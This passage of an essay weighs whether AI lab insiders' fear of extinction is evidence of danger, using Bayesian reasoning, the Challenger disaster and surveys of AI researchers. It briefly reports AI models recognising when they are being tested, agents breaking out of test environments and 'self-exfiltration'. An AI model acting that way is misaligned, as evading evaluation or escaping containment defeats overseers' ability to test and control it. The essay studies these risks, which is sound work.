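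Narayanan and Kapoor add that scoring rules barely detect people who exaggerate rare risks. They compare a forecaster who gives the true probability of every event with one who does the same but never goes below 1%. For a one-in-a-million event, the second forecaster's estimate is 10,000 times too high. The two forecast different sets of events, with true probabilities spread evenly from 0 to 1. Under the Brier score, a common way of grading forecasts, Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that each would need to make about a trillion forecasts before the first had a 95% chance of scoring better.

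The trillion figure depends heavily on this set-up, in which only one event in a hundred is rare enough for the two forecasters to disagree about it. If both answered the same questions, all about events with probabilities below 1%, about a thousand questions would be enough. That is still a lot, but it suggests that forecasters could be tested on smaller AI disasters.

In *The problem with P(doom)*, the economist Tim Harford (2026) describes a project that uses AI systems to estimate the chances of AI disasters of many sizes. Philip Tetlock, who made his name by scoring expert predictions, is part of the project. The smallest disasters would kill a thousand people or cost a billion pounds, and the largest would kill a tenth of the world's population. People can observe the smaller disasters and may learn something from them about the larger ones. The systems put the chance that AI kills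 about a billion people at less than 0.5% by 2030 and less than 5% by 2050. Extinction by 2036 would be one way for that to happen by 2050, so their figure for it should also be below 5%, less than half of Hubinger's. But these systems have no track record of forecasting catastrophes either.

Showing the working behind an estimate doesn't solve the problem, because somebody still has to guess the inputs. In *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, an older entry in a contest on AI risk, Bates calculated a chance of about 1.6% that out-of-control AI would cause a catastrophe, but stressed that the uncertainty in such a calculation spans several orders of magnitude. Readers can see which step they disagree with, which they can't do with Hubinger's post.

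The complaint about method supports a weaker conclusion than some critics draw from it. If nobody has a sound way to estimate the risk, a figure of 0.1% is no better founded than one of 10%. Shendruk quotes Narayanan and Kapoor as saying that forecasters have no special knowledge that makes their hunches better than anyone else's. They wrote that about participants in a 2022 forecasting tournament, and it doesn't necessarily apply to people who work with unreleased models in 2026. They were also arguing about public policy, where they said a government owes an explanation to the people its decisions burden and a guess can't provide one. They didn't object to companies using such forecasts privately.

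Molly Hickman, who worked for the forecasting site Metaculus, argued in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* (2024) that putting probabilities on unique events is useful, including for policy. One reason, according to a forum's summary of the essay, is that explicit probabilities let people track who accurately predicts AI progress. Numbers also make a belief clearer. An executive who calls AI risk "serious" could mean almost anything, but when Hubinger says "more than 10%", people know he doesn't mean one in a thousand. His figure is best read as a clear report of how worried he is.

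### A mistake that experts could share

The psychologist Steven Pinker separates the person from the belief more sharply than the other critics. In *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, Pinker (2026) declined Alexander's challenge to a public debate about AI. He called Alexander's integrity "inspiring" but most of the extinction scenarios "preposterous". Alexander doesn't work at a lab, but he co-wrote *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario in which AI exterminates humanity with biological weapons. Pinker (2026) begins *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* with that ending and notes that Alexander has put the chance of extinction between one in five and one in three.

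Pinker takes the same attitude to the people who build AI. He thinks their arguments need much more scrutiny, according to the notes to a podcast interview with him, *AI Doomsday Predictions Don't Add Up* (Shermer, 2026). The notes also raise the question of where the precise-sounding odds come from.

Pinker first questions the idea of intelligence behind the extinction scenarios, which he thinks treat it as a single quantity that can keep rising until a machine knows everything. In his view, any intelligent system is good at some problems and bad at others, and it can learn about the world only by observing and experimenting. If he is right, insiders could be honest, well informed about their own models and almost unanimous, yet still be wrong because they share a mistaken idea of intelligence, and surveying more of them would not reveal the mistake.

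Alexander (2026), in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, replied that his own argument needs no special theory of intelligence. He argued that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 in the ordinary sense of the word, and that later models will be more intelligent still and eventually surpass people. He also reminded Pinker of some failed predictions, such as Pinker's 2022 guess that larger models would keep making basic arithmetic mistakes. Alexander had expected the mistakes to stop, and GPT-4 could add small numbers without trouble.

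Pinker's record is a reason not to take his word about AI, but his argument doesn't depend on readers trusting him. In an older essay, *Rule Thinkers In, Not Out*, Alexander recommended treating Pinker as "a black box who occasionally spits out ideas, opinions, and arguments" for other people to evaluate. Outsiders could treat Hubinger the same way.

### Judging the argument and ignoring the speaker

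Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), ask readers to examine "arguments about AI, rather than arguments about the people standing nearby". They make this request on a page of the book's online supplement, *Isn't this all just fear-mongering by AI leaders to increase status*, where they answer "No" and then argue that the question is mostly a distraction. They say the motives of chief executives can help people decide how far to trust those executives, but can't show how a superintelligent machine would behave. The danger could be real whether or not talking about it makes money.

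Yudkowsky explained the principle in terms of probability years before anyone founded OpenAI or Anthropic. He imagined a sprinkler that is on for a tenth of the night and, while on, makes the pavement slippery 90% of the time. Someone who knows only that it is night should put the chance of slippery pavement at 9%. Someone who knows that the sprinkler is on should put it at 90%, and learning that it is also night should not change that estimate, because night affects the pavement only through the sprinkler. Probability theorists say that the sprinkler "screens off" the night.

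A public argument can screen off the belief of an expert in the same way. Let H be the hypothesis that a well-informed estimate of the risk would be high, and let A be the public argument for it, including how good that argument is. Suppose that the truth of H can influence an insider's belief only through A. Then someone who already knows A should consider the insider just as likely to hold the belief if H is true as if H is false. The likelihood ratio of the belief is 1, and so

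P(H | A, belief) = P(H | A).

On this view, an insider's belief gives no further evidence of danger to someone who has fully assessed the argument behind it. If an outsider has done so and put the risk from AI at 10%, hearing that a thousand insiders find the argument convincing should leave the estimate at 10%. For someone who hasn't read the argument, the insiders' belief can still be evidence that a good one exists.

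Very few outsiders can assess the argument fully. Gowers, who holds a Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, recalls recording a three-hour conversation about extinction with Yudkowsky in January 2025. The recording was never released. Gowers thinks this was probably because he took the risk much less seriously than Yudkowsky and could offer little beyond a newcomer's objections. His later reading, including Yudkowsky and Soares's book, did not settle the question for him.

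A reader who might be mistaken about an argument can still learn from a better judge's opinion. Suppose a reader starts with even odds that an argument is sound, and generally finds 60% of sound arguments and 40% of flawed ones convincing. If this argument convinces the reader, they should be 60% confident that it is sound. Now suppose an insider agrees, and that this insider is convinced by 80% of sound arguments and 20% of flawed ones, with mistakes unrelated to the reader's. The reader should then be about 86% confident. But if the insider would also be convinced by 80% of flawed arguments about AI danger, the agreement adds no evidence and the reader should stay at 60%.

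Yudkowsky acknowledges that some reliance on authority is unavoidable. An expert is more likely to know about opposing evidence, and decades of experience can produce good intuitions that no one could fully write down. He thinks this advantage is usually small and that a strong argument easily outweighs it.

The formula also fails if insiders have unpublished evidence, as they do, because the truth can then affect their beliefs in ways that outsiders can't see. When METR, an independent evaluator, estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, probably in large part because AI was helping with the research, Anthropic withheld most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Claims that there is no evidence of AI speeding up AI research are therefore out of date, and an outsider who has read every public argument still lacks some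 of what insiders know. This doesn't show how much of insiders' fear of extinction rests on such evidence. But insiders who have relevant evidence can often at least say what kind it is, so Ball was right to want CNN to ask a second question.

On the same page of their supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares do mention a Nobel laureate, the most cited living scientist, a series of whistleblowers and hundreds of nervous researchers, but they do so to persuade readers to engage with the arguments. That is a sensible use of authority for people who can't read everything.

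Neither author is trying to reassure anyone. Shendruk lists Yudkowsky's p(doom) as more than 95%, and both want to stop the race to superintelligence. Someone could follow their advice, give the insiders' fear no weight, and still reach a far higher estimate of the danger than Hubinger's. They even complain that the labs "routinely downplay this issue".

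## The view that insiders understate the danger

When Yudkowsky and Soares complain that the labs downplay the danger, they could mean that insiders believe it is worse than they say. If so, outsiders could learn more by getting insiders to speak freely. But they could also mean that insiders themselves think the danger is smaller than the evidence suggests, in which case even a completely frank conversation would leave the listener too calm.

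### Why insiders might hold back

Coxon said many executives and senior researchers sound calmer in the press than in private. He was in a position to know, but he named nobody, so outsiders can't compare any particular executive's public and private statements. CNN interviews excerpted in Slashdot's *AI Insiders Issue New Warnings* (2026) fit his account. One unnamed employee of a leading company said fear of what AI could do to humanity kept them up at night. A researcher who had recently left another company said the subject comes up all the time at parties in Silicon Valley.

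In an online discussion, a researcher at a frontier lab explained how ordinary corporate caution leads insiders to understate the danger in public. Employees need permission to talk to journalists or appear on podcasts, and companies tend to give it to people they trust not to cause alarming headlines. Someone who wants to keep that permission may say "self-exfiltration" when they mean an AI escaping from the data centre. The press office often insists on the right to edit the recording. The researcher considered all this normal for a large company, and advised listeners to assume that anyone who publicly represents a large company is not fully speaking their mind.

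Some of the limits were in contracts. The non-disparagement agreement that Kokotajlo refused to sign also forbade departing OpenAI employees to mention that it existed, so outsiders could not tell whether former employees who didn't criticize the company were content or had been silenced. After the terms became public in May 2024, OpenAI removed the non-disparagement clause from its standard exit papers and released most former employees from it. Anthropic had never tied non-disparagement promises to equity, but Sam McCandlish, one of its founders, acknowledged that summer that its standard severance agreements had included them. He said the company would not enforce them against people who raised safety concerns.

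On 4 June 2024, thirteen current and former AI lab employees, eleven from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind, published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". Kokotajlo and Nanda signed by name, but six signatories stayed anonymous, including all four who still worked at OpenAI. The signatories argued that AI companies know a great deal about the risks of their systems and have little obligation to share it. They said whistleblower protections were not enough because they mostly cover illegal acts, and much of what worried the signatories was legal.

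The signatories asked the companies to drop any agreement that stops people from criticising them over risk, and to let staff raise concerns anonymously with the board, regulators and an independent body. They also wanted a culture of open criticism, and a promise not to punish anyone who published confidential information about risks after other channels had failed. They accepted that companies could still protect trade secrets.

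Lab staff can speak more freely now. In 2025 California passed a law that forbids developers of the most capable models from punishing safety staff who report a catastrophic danger to the authorities or their managers, though it does not protect those who go to the press. In September 2026 Hubinger and Marks confirmed Coxon's account under their own names while working at Anthropic. The blogger paddo (2026) reports in *I Agree With Jacob* that Amodei then told CNN, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him." Later that month, current employees of OpenAI and DeepMind gave similar warnings on video for Palisade Research, a safety non-profit. The Jerusalem Post reports that some participants also said the labs celebrate people who build new models more than people who urge caution. Staff who stay quiet today may be protecting their careers, but they are less likely to be protecting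 vested shares than those who stayed quiet in early 2024.

When insiders hold back, it mostly changes what outsiders should infer from silence. Suppose that only a third of the frightened insiders in the earlier example are willing to speak, however great the danger is. The probabilities of hearing fear fall from 0.9 and 0.6 to 0.3 and 0.2, but the likelihood ratio is still 1.5, so hearing an insider voice fear raises the outsider's estimate from 10% to about 14%, as before. If every frightened insider spoke freely, hearing no fear from an insider would lower the estimate to 2.7%. If only a third speak, it lowers the estimate only to 8.9%. The public silence of thousands of lab employees is therefore not much reason for comfort.

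### What Anthropic published and what it knew

In August 2026, Anthropic published a Risk Report, its regular assessment of the dangers of its own models. It wrote that AI had sped up its research a good deal, though "not yet by a factor of 2". That autumn, METR was able to compare the public report with the private version. According to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just under two. The company thought this more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall."

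METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private report. It suggested that readers would have learned more if Anthropic had called the figure roughly two. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

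This is good evidence that Anthropic held back, though on a small scale. The public sentence was defensible, since 1.97 is less than 2, but Anthropic left out its own doubt about whether the sentence was true. The understatement was about how fast the research was going rather than how likely AI is to kill anyone. Speed still matters to how dangerous AI is, because the sequence insiders fear begins with AI systems improving AI systems.

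Outsiders cannot see how much else Anthropic left out. Anthropic said it withheld so much of METR's evidence because the material could help other developers go faster, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the withheld material included estimates of algorithmic progress and details of what might slow the research down. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, takes METR to be implying that the full case is stronger than the published one, but METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

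Outside reviewers also have reasons to soften their criticism. Bot Mutiny notes METR's disclosure that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies. Anthropic also dropped a planned check on how it divides its computing power between safety and making models more capable. It could have vetoed publication of a separate review of what the August report said about misalignment, meaning AI that pursues aims its developers did not intend. In that review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) state that they changed none of their conclusions and that Anthropic made no redactions.

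Anthropic also published things that make it look bad. In the August report it raised its rating of catastrophic misalignment risk from "very low" to "low", and revealed a model it had built but did not plan to release. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* bases its headline on the same report. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, welcomed the document because some of what it revealed was alarming and the company had no duty to reveal it. In his November article he adds that people with inside information had been saying loudly for some time that the situation was grim, so the METR findings should not have surprised anyone. Anthropic is open about its worry, but it withholds much of what outsiders would need to check whether the worry is justified.

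### How NASA's managers came to trust the shuttle

The American space shuttle is probably the best-documented case of experts who sincerely underestimated a danger they worked with every day. On 28 January 1986, the shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, and all seven people aboard died. The physicist Richard Feynman served on the commission that investigated. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, his appendix to its report, he wrote that working engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle and its crew at roughly 1 in 100 per flight, while managers put it at 1 in 100,000. At the managers' rate, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose only one.

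NASA flew 135 shuttle missions and lost two orbiters, Challenger and, in 2003, Columbia. If the true risk was 1 in 100 per flight, the engineers' figure, the chance of losing at least two was about 39%. If it was 1 in 100,000, the managers' figure, the chance was about one in a million. The record therefore supports the engineers' figure over the managers', because losing at least two was more than 400,000 times as likely under it.

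Feynman supported the higher figure with flight records. Louis Ullian, the range safety officer, had studied nearly 2,900 flights of solid-fuel rockets like the shuttle's boosters and found that 121 had failed, or about 1 in 25. That rate includes new designs whose faults engineers later fixed. Feynman thought 1 in 50 was fair for a mature rocket, and that great care might bring the risk below 1 in 100, though probably not to 1 in 1,000. NASA officials replied that those rockets had carried no people, and that for a crewed vehicle the probability of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman could not tell whether they meant that it was close to 1 or that it ought to be.

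The managers also relied on the shuttle's record. It had flown 24 times before Challenger's last flight and had brought every crew home. But if the risk was 1 in 100 per flight, there was still a 79% chance of 24 safe flights in a row. If the risk was 1 in 100,000, as the managers claimed, the chance was almost 100%. That is only about 1.3 times as likely, so the record was only weak evidence for the managers' figure.

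On several successful flights, hot gas had eaten into the rubber O-rings that sealed the joints of the booster rockets. On one flight the damage was a third as deep as the cut that had made a ring fail in a test, and officials concluded that they had "a safety factor of three". Feynman compared this to a new bridge whose beam cracks a third of the way through under the load the bridge was built to carry. The bridge would have no safety factor left, because its engineers had not designed the beam to crack at all.

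*The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), by the sociologist Diane Vaughan, explains how such reasoning took hold. After the second shuttle flight, in 1981, engineers found unexpected erosion on a ring. They studied it and accepted the risk, concluding that the ring could survive much worse and that a second ring would hold if the first failed. The next time they saw similar damage, it was within their experience. When worse damage appeared, they did another analysis and accepted that too. Vaughan calls this the normalisation of deviance. In her account, engineers as well as managers took part, without knowingly gambling with the crew's lives. They followed the procedures, and each decision looked reasonable beside the one before it.

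Engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, advised against launching Challenger in unusually cold weather. By then they were arguing against years of decisions they had helped to make, and their managers overruled them. Similarly, pieces of foam had broken off the fuel tank and hit shuttles before Columbia's last flight, and NASA had come to see this as a maintenance problem. In 2003 a piece of foam made a hole in Columbia's wing, and the shuttle broke up as it returned through the atmosphere.

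### Are AI labs like NASA?

Something similar could be happening at AI labs. Coxon told Axios that models which know when someone is testing them used to be science fiction, but are now "just a daily fact of working with these AIs". A researcher who sees this every day without coming to harm may stop treating it as a warning, and the same could happen with models that break out of their test environments. If so, insiders would be less afraid than a newcomer with the same evidence, and their fear would understate the danger.

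The labs have responded to such incidents, though. After the break-outs of summer 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both said they were pausing some evaluations while they added monitoring and other safeguards, according to MPR News' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026). Anthropic's official risk rating also went up over the year. NASA, by contrast, kept flying with eroded seals, and its standards loosened. Still, both labs released new models that September, although OpenAI held back a more powerful one.

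The shuttle comparison is weakest on the numbers. Feynman could support the engineers' estimate with evidence from thousands of rocket flights, cracked turbine blades and engines that failed on the test stand. Nobody has a record of AI catastrophes. Researchers can count break-outs, but no one knows how often, if ever, they would lead to catastrophe. So Hubinger's 10% lacks the kind of support that the engineers' 1 in 100 had, and the shuttle gives no reason to think that the true figure is higher than his.

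Feynman collected estimates of the chance that the space shuttle's main engines would cause a flight to fail. Managers said 1 in 100,000, engineers at Rocketdyne, which built the engines, said 1 in 10,000, and NASA's own engineers at its Marshall centre said 1 in 300. An independent engineer who advised NASA, and who had the least at stake, said 1 or 2 in 100. The Marshall engineers' estimate was more than thirty times Rocketdyne's. This gap between engineers supports the view that insiders understate the danger more strongly than the usual contrast between engineers and managers does, because it suggests that technical staff can also be too confident in what they have built.

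The people in charge of AI labs are among those warning of the danger. The open letter of July 2026 about pacing AI development warned that capabilities could grow "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems." Amodei signed it, according to *Regulation and Frontier Governance* (2026). NASA's managers gave no such warning about the shuttle. If Marks is right that concern at the labs rises with seniority, the pattern is the reverse of NASA's.

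Insiders give up little by voicing some of this alarm. Anthropic plans to tell potential investors that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", The Jerusalem Post reports, but companies that sell shares list every risk they can think of, partly to protect themselves against lawsuits. Amodei also only partly agreed with Coxon. Coxon had suggested that a temporary ban on improving models might be necessary, but Amodei wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress", as paddo points out. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at both OpenAI and DeepMind, says the companies use "pacing" to mean "don't speed up a lot".

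Still, lab leaders who continue despite a danger they acknowledge differ from the shuttle's managers at NASA, who launched because they thought it was safe. Lab leaders say that their work is dangerous and that others would do it less carefully if they stopped. They may be wrong about what others would do, but that is not a reason to think they underestimate the risk.

Anthropic's official "low" and Hubinger's 10% are estimates of different risks, although the gap between them also looks like the gap at NASA. The company was rating models that existed in July 2026, while Hubinger was talking about superintelligence within a decade. He also says that the risk from present models is low.

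### How to check

If insiders are holding back, they should sound more worried in anonymous surveys than in public. There is little evidence so far, and it doesn't clearly show this. The former employee who spoke to CNN anonymously said that most people in the field "would say there's some chance of it killing everyone", which is milder than what Hubinger wrote under his own name. But the people who speak under their own names are probably the boldest, so a fair test would have to ask everyone the same question.

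Employees might not trust a promise of anonymity from their employer or a pollster, but survey researchers have a way around this. They give half the staff four harmless statements and ask only how many they agree with. The other half get the same four plus a fifth, such as "AI is at least 10% likely to kill everyone within ten years". If the first group agrees with 2.1 statements on average and the second with 2.6, then about half of the staff agree with the fifth statement, and nobody has had to say whether they do. If only a fifth of the staff would say they agree under their own names, many are hiding their view.

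The view also predicts that people who have left will be more worried than people who stay. Comparing the two groups would not prove much, because worried people may be more likely to leave. Following the same people over time would be better. Suppose an employee publicly gives a 5% chance of extinction while at a lab and 20% a year after leaving. If they had already answered 20% in an anonymous survey before leaving, they were holding back in public. If their anonymous answer was also 5%, they changed their mind after they left, as one would expect if life inside the lab had made them complacent. Researchers would also have to survey colleagues who stayed, at the same times, in case events during the year had made everyone more worried.

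If all insiders were complacent, asking them what they think would not reveal it. Outsiders would have to examine the same internal evidence and see whether it alarmed them more. METR's staff did this for the speed of research at Anthropic. Brinsa reports that McCandlish, who is now responsible for the company's safety policy, wrote afterwards that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. Anthropic's private view on this question was therefore close to that of informed outsiders, and its public report was calmer than its private view.

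## Who joins, who leaves and who answers surveys

An anonymous survey could show how many insiders are afraid, but not how they became afraid. Some may have become afraid because of what they saw at work, which is a learning effect. Others may have been afraid before they joined. If fearful people are more likely to join a lab, stay there or answer questions about their fear, this selection effect will make fear more common among the insiders surveyed than elsewhere, even if the work has changed nobody's mind.

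### How a lab could fill up with frightened people

In a hypothetical pool of 10,000 engineers who could work at a frontier lab, 5%, or 500, fear that AI will kill everyone. The lab hires 1% of the other 9,500, or 95 people. The fearful engineers join at ten times that rate, perhaps because they want to make AI safer, which adds 50 more. About 34% of the lab's 145 staff then hold the fear, nearly seven times the share in the pool, even though nobody has learned anything from working there.

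Under these assumptions the share would be 34% whether the danger was great or small, so the gap between 5% and 34% has a likelihood ratio of 1 and is not evidence of danger. The engineers may have good reasons for their fear, but they had them before they applied.

Departures can undo all this. In a lab that hires at a steady pace, the number of frightened staff depends on how many join each year and how long they stay. Let the odds of fear be the number of people who hold it divided by the number who don't, which is 1/19 among the 10,000 engineers. Then

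odds inside = odds outside × relative joining rate × relative length of stay.

If frightened engineers join at ten times the usual rate and stay as long as everyone else, the odds that an engineer inside the lab is frightened are 10/19, which gives the 34% above. If stress drives them out in a third of the usual time, the odds fall to 10/57 and the frightened share to about 15%. If they last only a tenth as long, the share is 5%, the same as outside. And if most of them refuse to apply, the lab could be calmer than the rest of the profession even though nobody inside has seen anything reassuring.

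Selection can also make widespread fear among insiders some evidence of danger. Perhaps the engineers who understood early how far AI would go were both more frightened by it and more eager to work on it, so labs attracted people with better judgement. Amodei and Christiano, who were already working on safety in 2017, are plausible examples. But labs hire people for their skill at building and studying models, and someone can foresee that models will improve without knowing whether they will kill anyone.

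### Arrivals and departures

Several of the best-known insiders were afraid of AI before they arrived at the labs. Hubinger worked at MIRI before he joined Anthropic. Christiano had given a 50% chance of doom years before he returned to OpenAI. Kokotajlo had studied AI risk at non-profits before OpenAI hired him.

This is to be expected of safety researchers, because someone who thinks AI is harmless has little reason to apply for a job making it safe. Hubinger, Marks, Benton and Nanda all do such work. Coxon worked on pretraining, which attracts people for many other reasons. The histories of pretraining staff would therefore be better evidence than Hubinger's of whether working in a lab makes people afraid.

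There is also evidence in the other direction: one OpenAI employee has written that many worried people refuse to work at a lab, and that others join and then leave because of the stress. Refusals are nearly impossible to count because no one has a record of the engineers who never apply. Departures are easier to see. Kokotajlo's and Coxon's are the most famous, but there have been others.

Many people who leave one lab go to another, which complicates any comparison between companies. Amodei and several colleagues left OpenAI to found Anthropic. Leike moved from OpenAI to Anthropic in 2024, and Coxon later did the same. If a lab has 1,000 staff, 200 of them frightened, and 100 of the frightened ones leave to start a rival, the frightened share falls from 20% to 11% at the first lab and is 100% at the new one. Such sorting could explain why Coxon found people at Anthropic more aware of the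 stakes than people at OpenAI, even if no one at Anthropic had seen anything worse than their former colleagues had.

No lab publishes the rates at which its worried and unworried staff join and leave, so outsiders cannot calculate the overall effect of selection. It almost certainly makes fear more common on safety teams, but it could make fear more or less common among the much larger number of people who build, run and sell the models.

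### What the surveys asked

Surveys of wider groups give some idea of how common the fear is among people who know AI. The largest series comes from AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace. In October 2023 it wrote to every researcher it could reach who had published at six leading venues for AI research. It offered most of those who took part $50, and 2,778 answered. The central question was how likely it was that future advances in AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human ...". In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues report that between 38% and 51% of respondents, depending on the wording, gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome that bad. A further 1,580 researchers answered the 2024 round, and AI Impacts published the results in 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*.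 Alexander relied on this survey when he wrote that over half of AI researchers gave at least 10%.

*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O’Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey with a very different result. A team at University College London ran it from 20 June to 22 July 2024, inviting 99,516 people who had recently published AI papers and analysing 4,260 responses. Only about 3% of those who answered the open question "What one thing most worries you about AI?" named existential risk. Malicious use, misuse, misinformation and lost jobs all came up more often.

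Other researchers have surveyed smaller groups more closely involved with the subject. In May 2021 Rob Bensinger of MIRI sent two questions to about 117 people who worked on long-term AI risk, and 44 replied (Bensinger (2021), *“Existential risk from AI” survey results*). In February 2026, 59 leaders and thinkers in AI safety and related fields gave their estimates before a summit on existential risk. The following month Nate Soares gave a talk at Harvard about the book he wrote with Yudkowsky, and the audience answered the same questions before and after it. Kestin and Soares (2026) give the results in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*.

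| Survey | Date | Who answered | What they estimated or named | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bensinger | May 2021 | 44 of about 117 specialists in long-term AI risk | Chance that the future is drastically worse than it could have been because AI systems don't do what their deployers intended | Median 30% |
| AI Impacts, 2023 round | October 2023 | 2,778 of about 20,000 published AI researchers | Chance of extinction or similarly severe disempowerment | Median 5% or 10%, depending on wording |
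| AI Impacts, 2024 round | 2024 | 1,580 published AI researchers | As in 2023 | Over half gave at least 10% |
| O’Donovan and colleagues | June–July 2024 | 4,260 of 99,516 authors of AI papers | The one thing that most worries them about AI | 3% named existential risk |
| Safety leaders | February 2026 | 59 people about to attend a summit | Chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 | Median 25% |
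| Kestin and Soares | March 2026 | 89 of about 180 people at a public talk | As in the 2023 round, if companies proceed largely unimpeded | Median between 40% and 60% before the talk |

None of these surveys took a random sample of frontier lab staff. Their questions also differ so much that the last column of the table can't be read as a ranking. Bensinger's question, for example, asked about a future drastically worse than it might have been. Everyone could still be alive in such a future, and one of his respondents complained that the phrase could describe a future far better than the present.

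### A main worry and a probability

The 3% from London and the half or so from AI Impacts could both be true of the same hundred people, because what worries someone most can differ from what they think is likely. Homeowners asked about their biggest worry will mention the roof, the damp or the mortgage. Hardly any will say fire, though nearly all of them think a fire is possible and most pay for insurance against one. A researcher can likewise put the chance of extinction at 10% and still worry most about misinformation, because it is happening now. Someone else might name extinction as the main worry while giving it a 1% chance, because so much would be lost.

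The open question also leaves people to think of extinction themselves, whereas a question about its probability mentions it. The 3% also depends on how the London team sorted the answers. They put fears about keeping AI aligned or under control in a separate category, which had 4% of responses. Each answer could go in up to three categories, so the two may overlap, and together they cover at most about 7%. Ananya Karanam, who sorted most of the answers, acknowledges that the 3% figure "doesn't tell the full story" (Karanam, in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*).

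Probability estimates have their own weakness, since they depend on how the question is worded. AI Impacts gave each respondent one of three versions of its extinction question, chosen at random. The median answer was 5% for a version about AI advances in general and 10% for a version only about extinction or disempowerment caused by a human inability to control AI. The narrower outcome cannot be more likely than the broader one, because losing control of AI is only one way AI could cause a catastrophe. The change in wording doubled the median, a difference as large as many that people argue about.

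Another study found a much bigger effect. Researchers told people about unlikely events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of dying by lightning, and then asked them to state the risk of extinction as one in some number. Their answers were nearly a million times lower than those of people asked in the usual way. AI Impacts' *FAQ*, a defence of the survey's methods, argues that this doesn't explain the 5% median. A respondent who meant one in a million but felt obliged to enter a whole number would have written 0 or 1, and it is hard to see why they would write 5. That seems right, but it doesn't show that people who write 5% hold that estimate firmly.

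Another London result suggests that many don't. In that survey, 87% of respondents thought AI's benefits outweighed or balanced its risks, and 9% thought the risks were greater. If around 45% of the same profession give at least a 10% chance to extinction or something like it, roughly a third of researchers must hold that view and also think AI's benefits at least match its risks. Some may expect benefits large enough to justify the risk. Others were probably thinking of today's AI when they weighed risks against benefits, and of AI in the distant future when they gave a probability. Hubinger works on the problem every day, so his figure is likely to be steadier than theirs.

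The probability question is closer to what Hubinger and others claimed in September. O'Donovan and colleagues object to asking such questions at all, because doing so implies that researchers have special access to the future and obscures how uncertain and varied their views are. Their own survey found that most AI researchers think little about extinction. An insider's 10% estimate may be common in the profession, but thinking about extinction all the time is unusual.

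### The people who did not answer

Most people contacted for these surveys never replied. About 15% of those contacted took the 2023 AI Impacts survey. For the London survey, 7.6% started the questionnaire, and the team analysed responses from about 4%. If worried researchers are more likely to reply than others, the results will exaggerate how common the worry is.

A rough calculation shows how much non-response could distort the result. Suppose 45% of respondents, near the middle of the 2023 range, gave at least a 10% chance of catastrophe. If people with that view were twice as likely to respond as everyone else, the true share in the profession would be about 29%. If they were half as likely, it would be about 62%. For the true share to be only 5%, they would have to be more than 15 times as likely to respond. Non-response could therefore make the survey estimate badly wrong, but the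 true share is unlikely to be close to zero.

At least one person, Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the questions and declined to take part because of them, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. The article also objects that asking for a probability of extinction promotes the idea that AI threatens humanity's existence. But few people can have declined because of the questions. The invitation described the topic only as the future of AI progress, and AI Impacts found that about 15% of those who looked at the questions left without answering any. Even if all of them thought extinction very unlikely, counting them would lower the 45% only to about 38%.

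AI Impacts also checked whether people devoted to the cause had driven up the numbers. It asked respondents how much they had thought about the social effects of machines smarter than people. About 10% said it was a particular interest. Among those who had thought about it little or very little, the median probability of extinction or disempowerment was 5%, the same as for all respondents. This is good evidence that campaigners did not produce the result. It also makes the profession's typical estimate slightly less informative, since people who had given the question little thought arrived at the same figure.

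Nonetheless, AI Impacts' survey was better protected against non-response than the London one, which offered no payment. AI Impacts also criticizes the London team for excluding a fifth of the completed questionnaires. The team says it kept only those from respondents who had ticked a consent box. The London survey's main result is fairly robust in any case. If researchers whose main worry is existential risk had been only half as likely to respond as others, correcting for this would raise their share from 3% to 7%.

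Both surveys found little difference between respondents at universities and those at companies. Karanam reports that the 3% was about the same in each group, and in the AI Impacts survey both groups gave a median of at least 5%. This fits Alexander's claim that insiders are no more alarmed than other experts, but doesn't confirm it, because "industry" in these surveys covers everyone from frontier labs to banks and carmakers. In the London survey, less than a quarter of respondents worked outside universities and research organisations. If they answered the open question as often as the rest, only about thirty of them can have named existential risk, too few for us to conclude anything about the handful who work at Anthropic or OpenAI.

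The surveys are also getting old, since researchers answered them in 2023 and 2024, before AI agents broke out of tests and the warnings of September 2026. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) describes a survey, reported in November 2026, in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned wanted to slow or stop the development of frontier AI. That is a view about policy, and people can want a slowdown because of jobs, concentrated power or crime.

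### Groups that chose themselves

Groups whose members have chosen to involve themselves more with AI risk tend to give higher estimates. The published researchers gave a median of 5% or 10%, the safety leaders 25%, and the Harvard audience about 50%. If knowledge of AI explained these differences, the safety leaders should have given the highest estimates, unless the Harvard audience knew more about AI.

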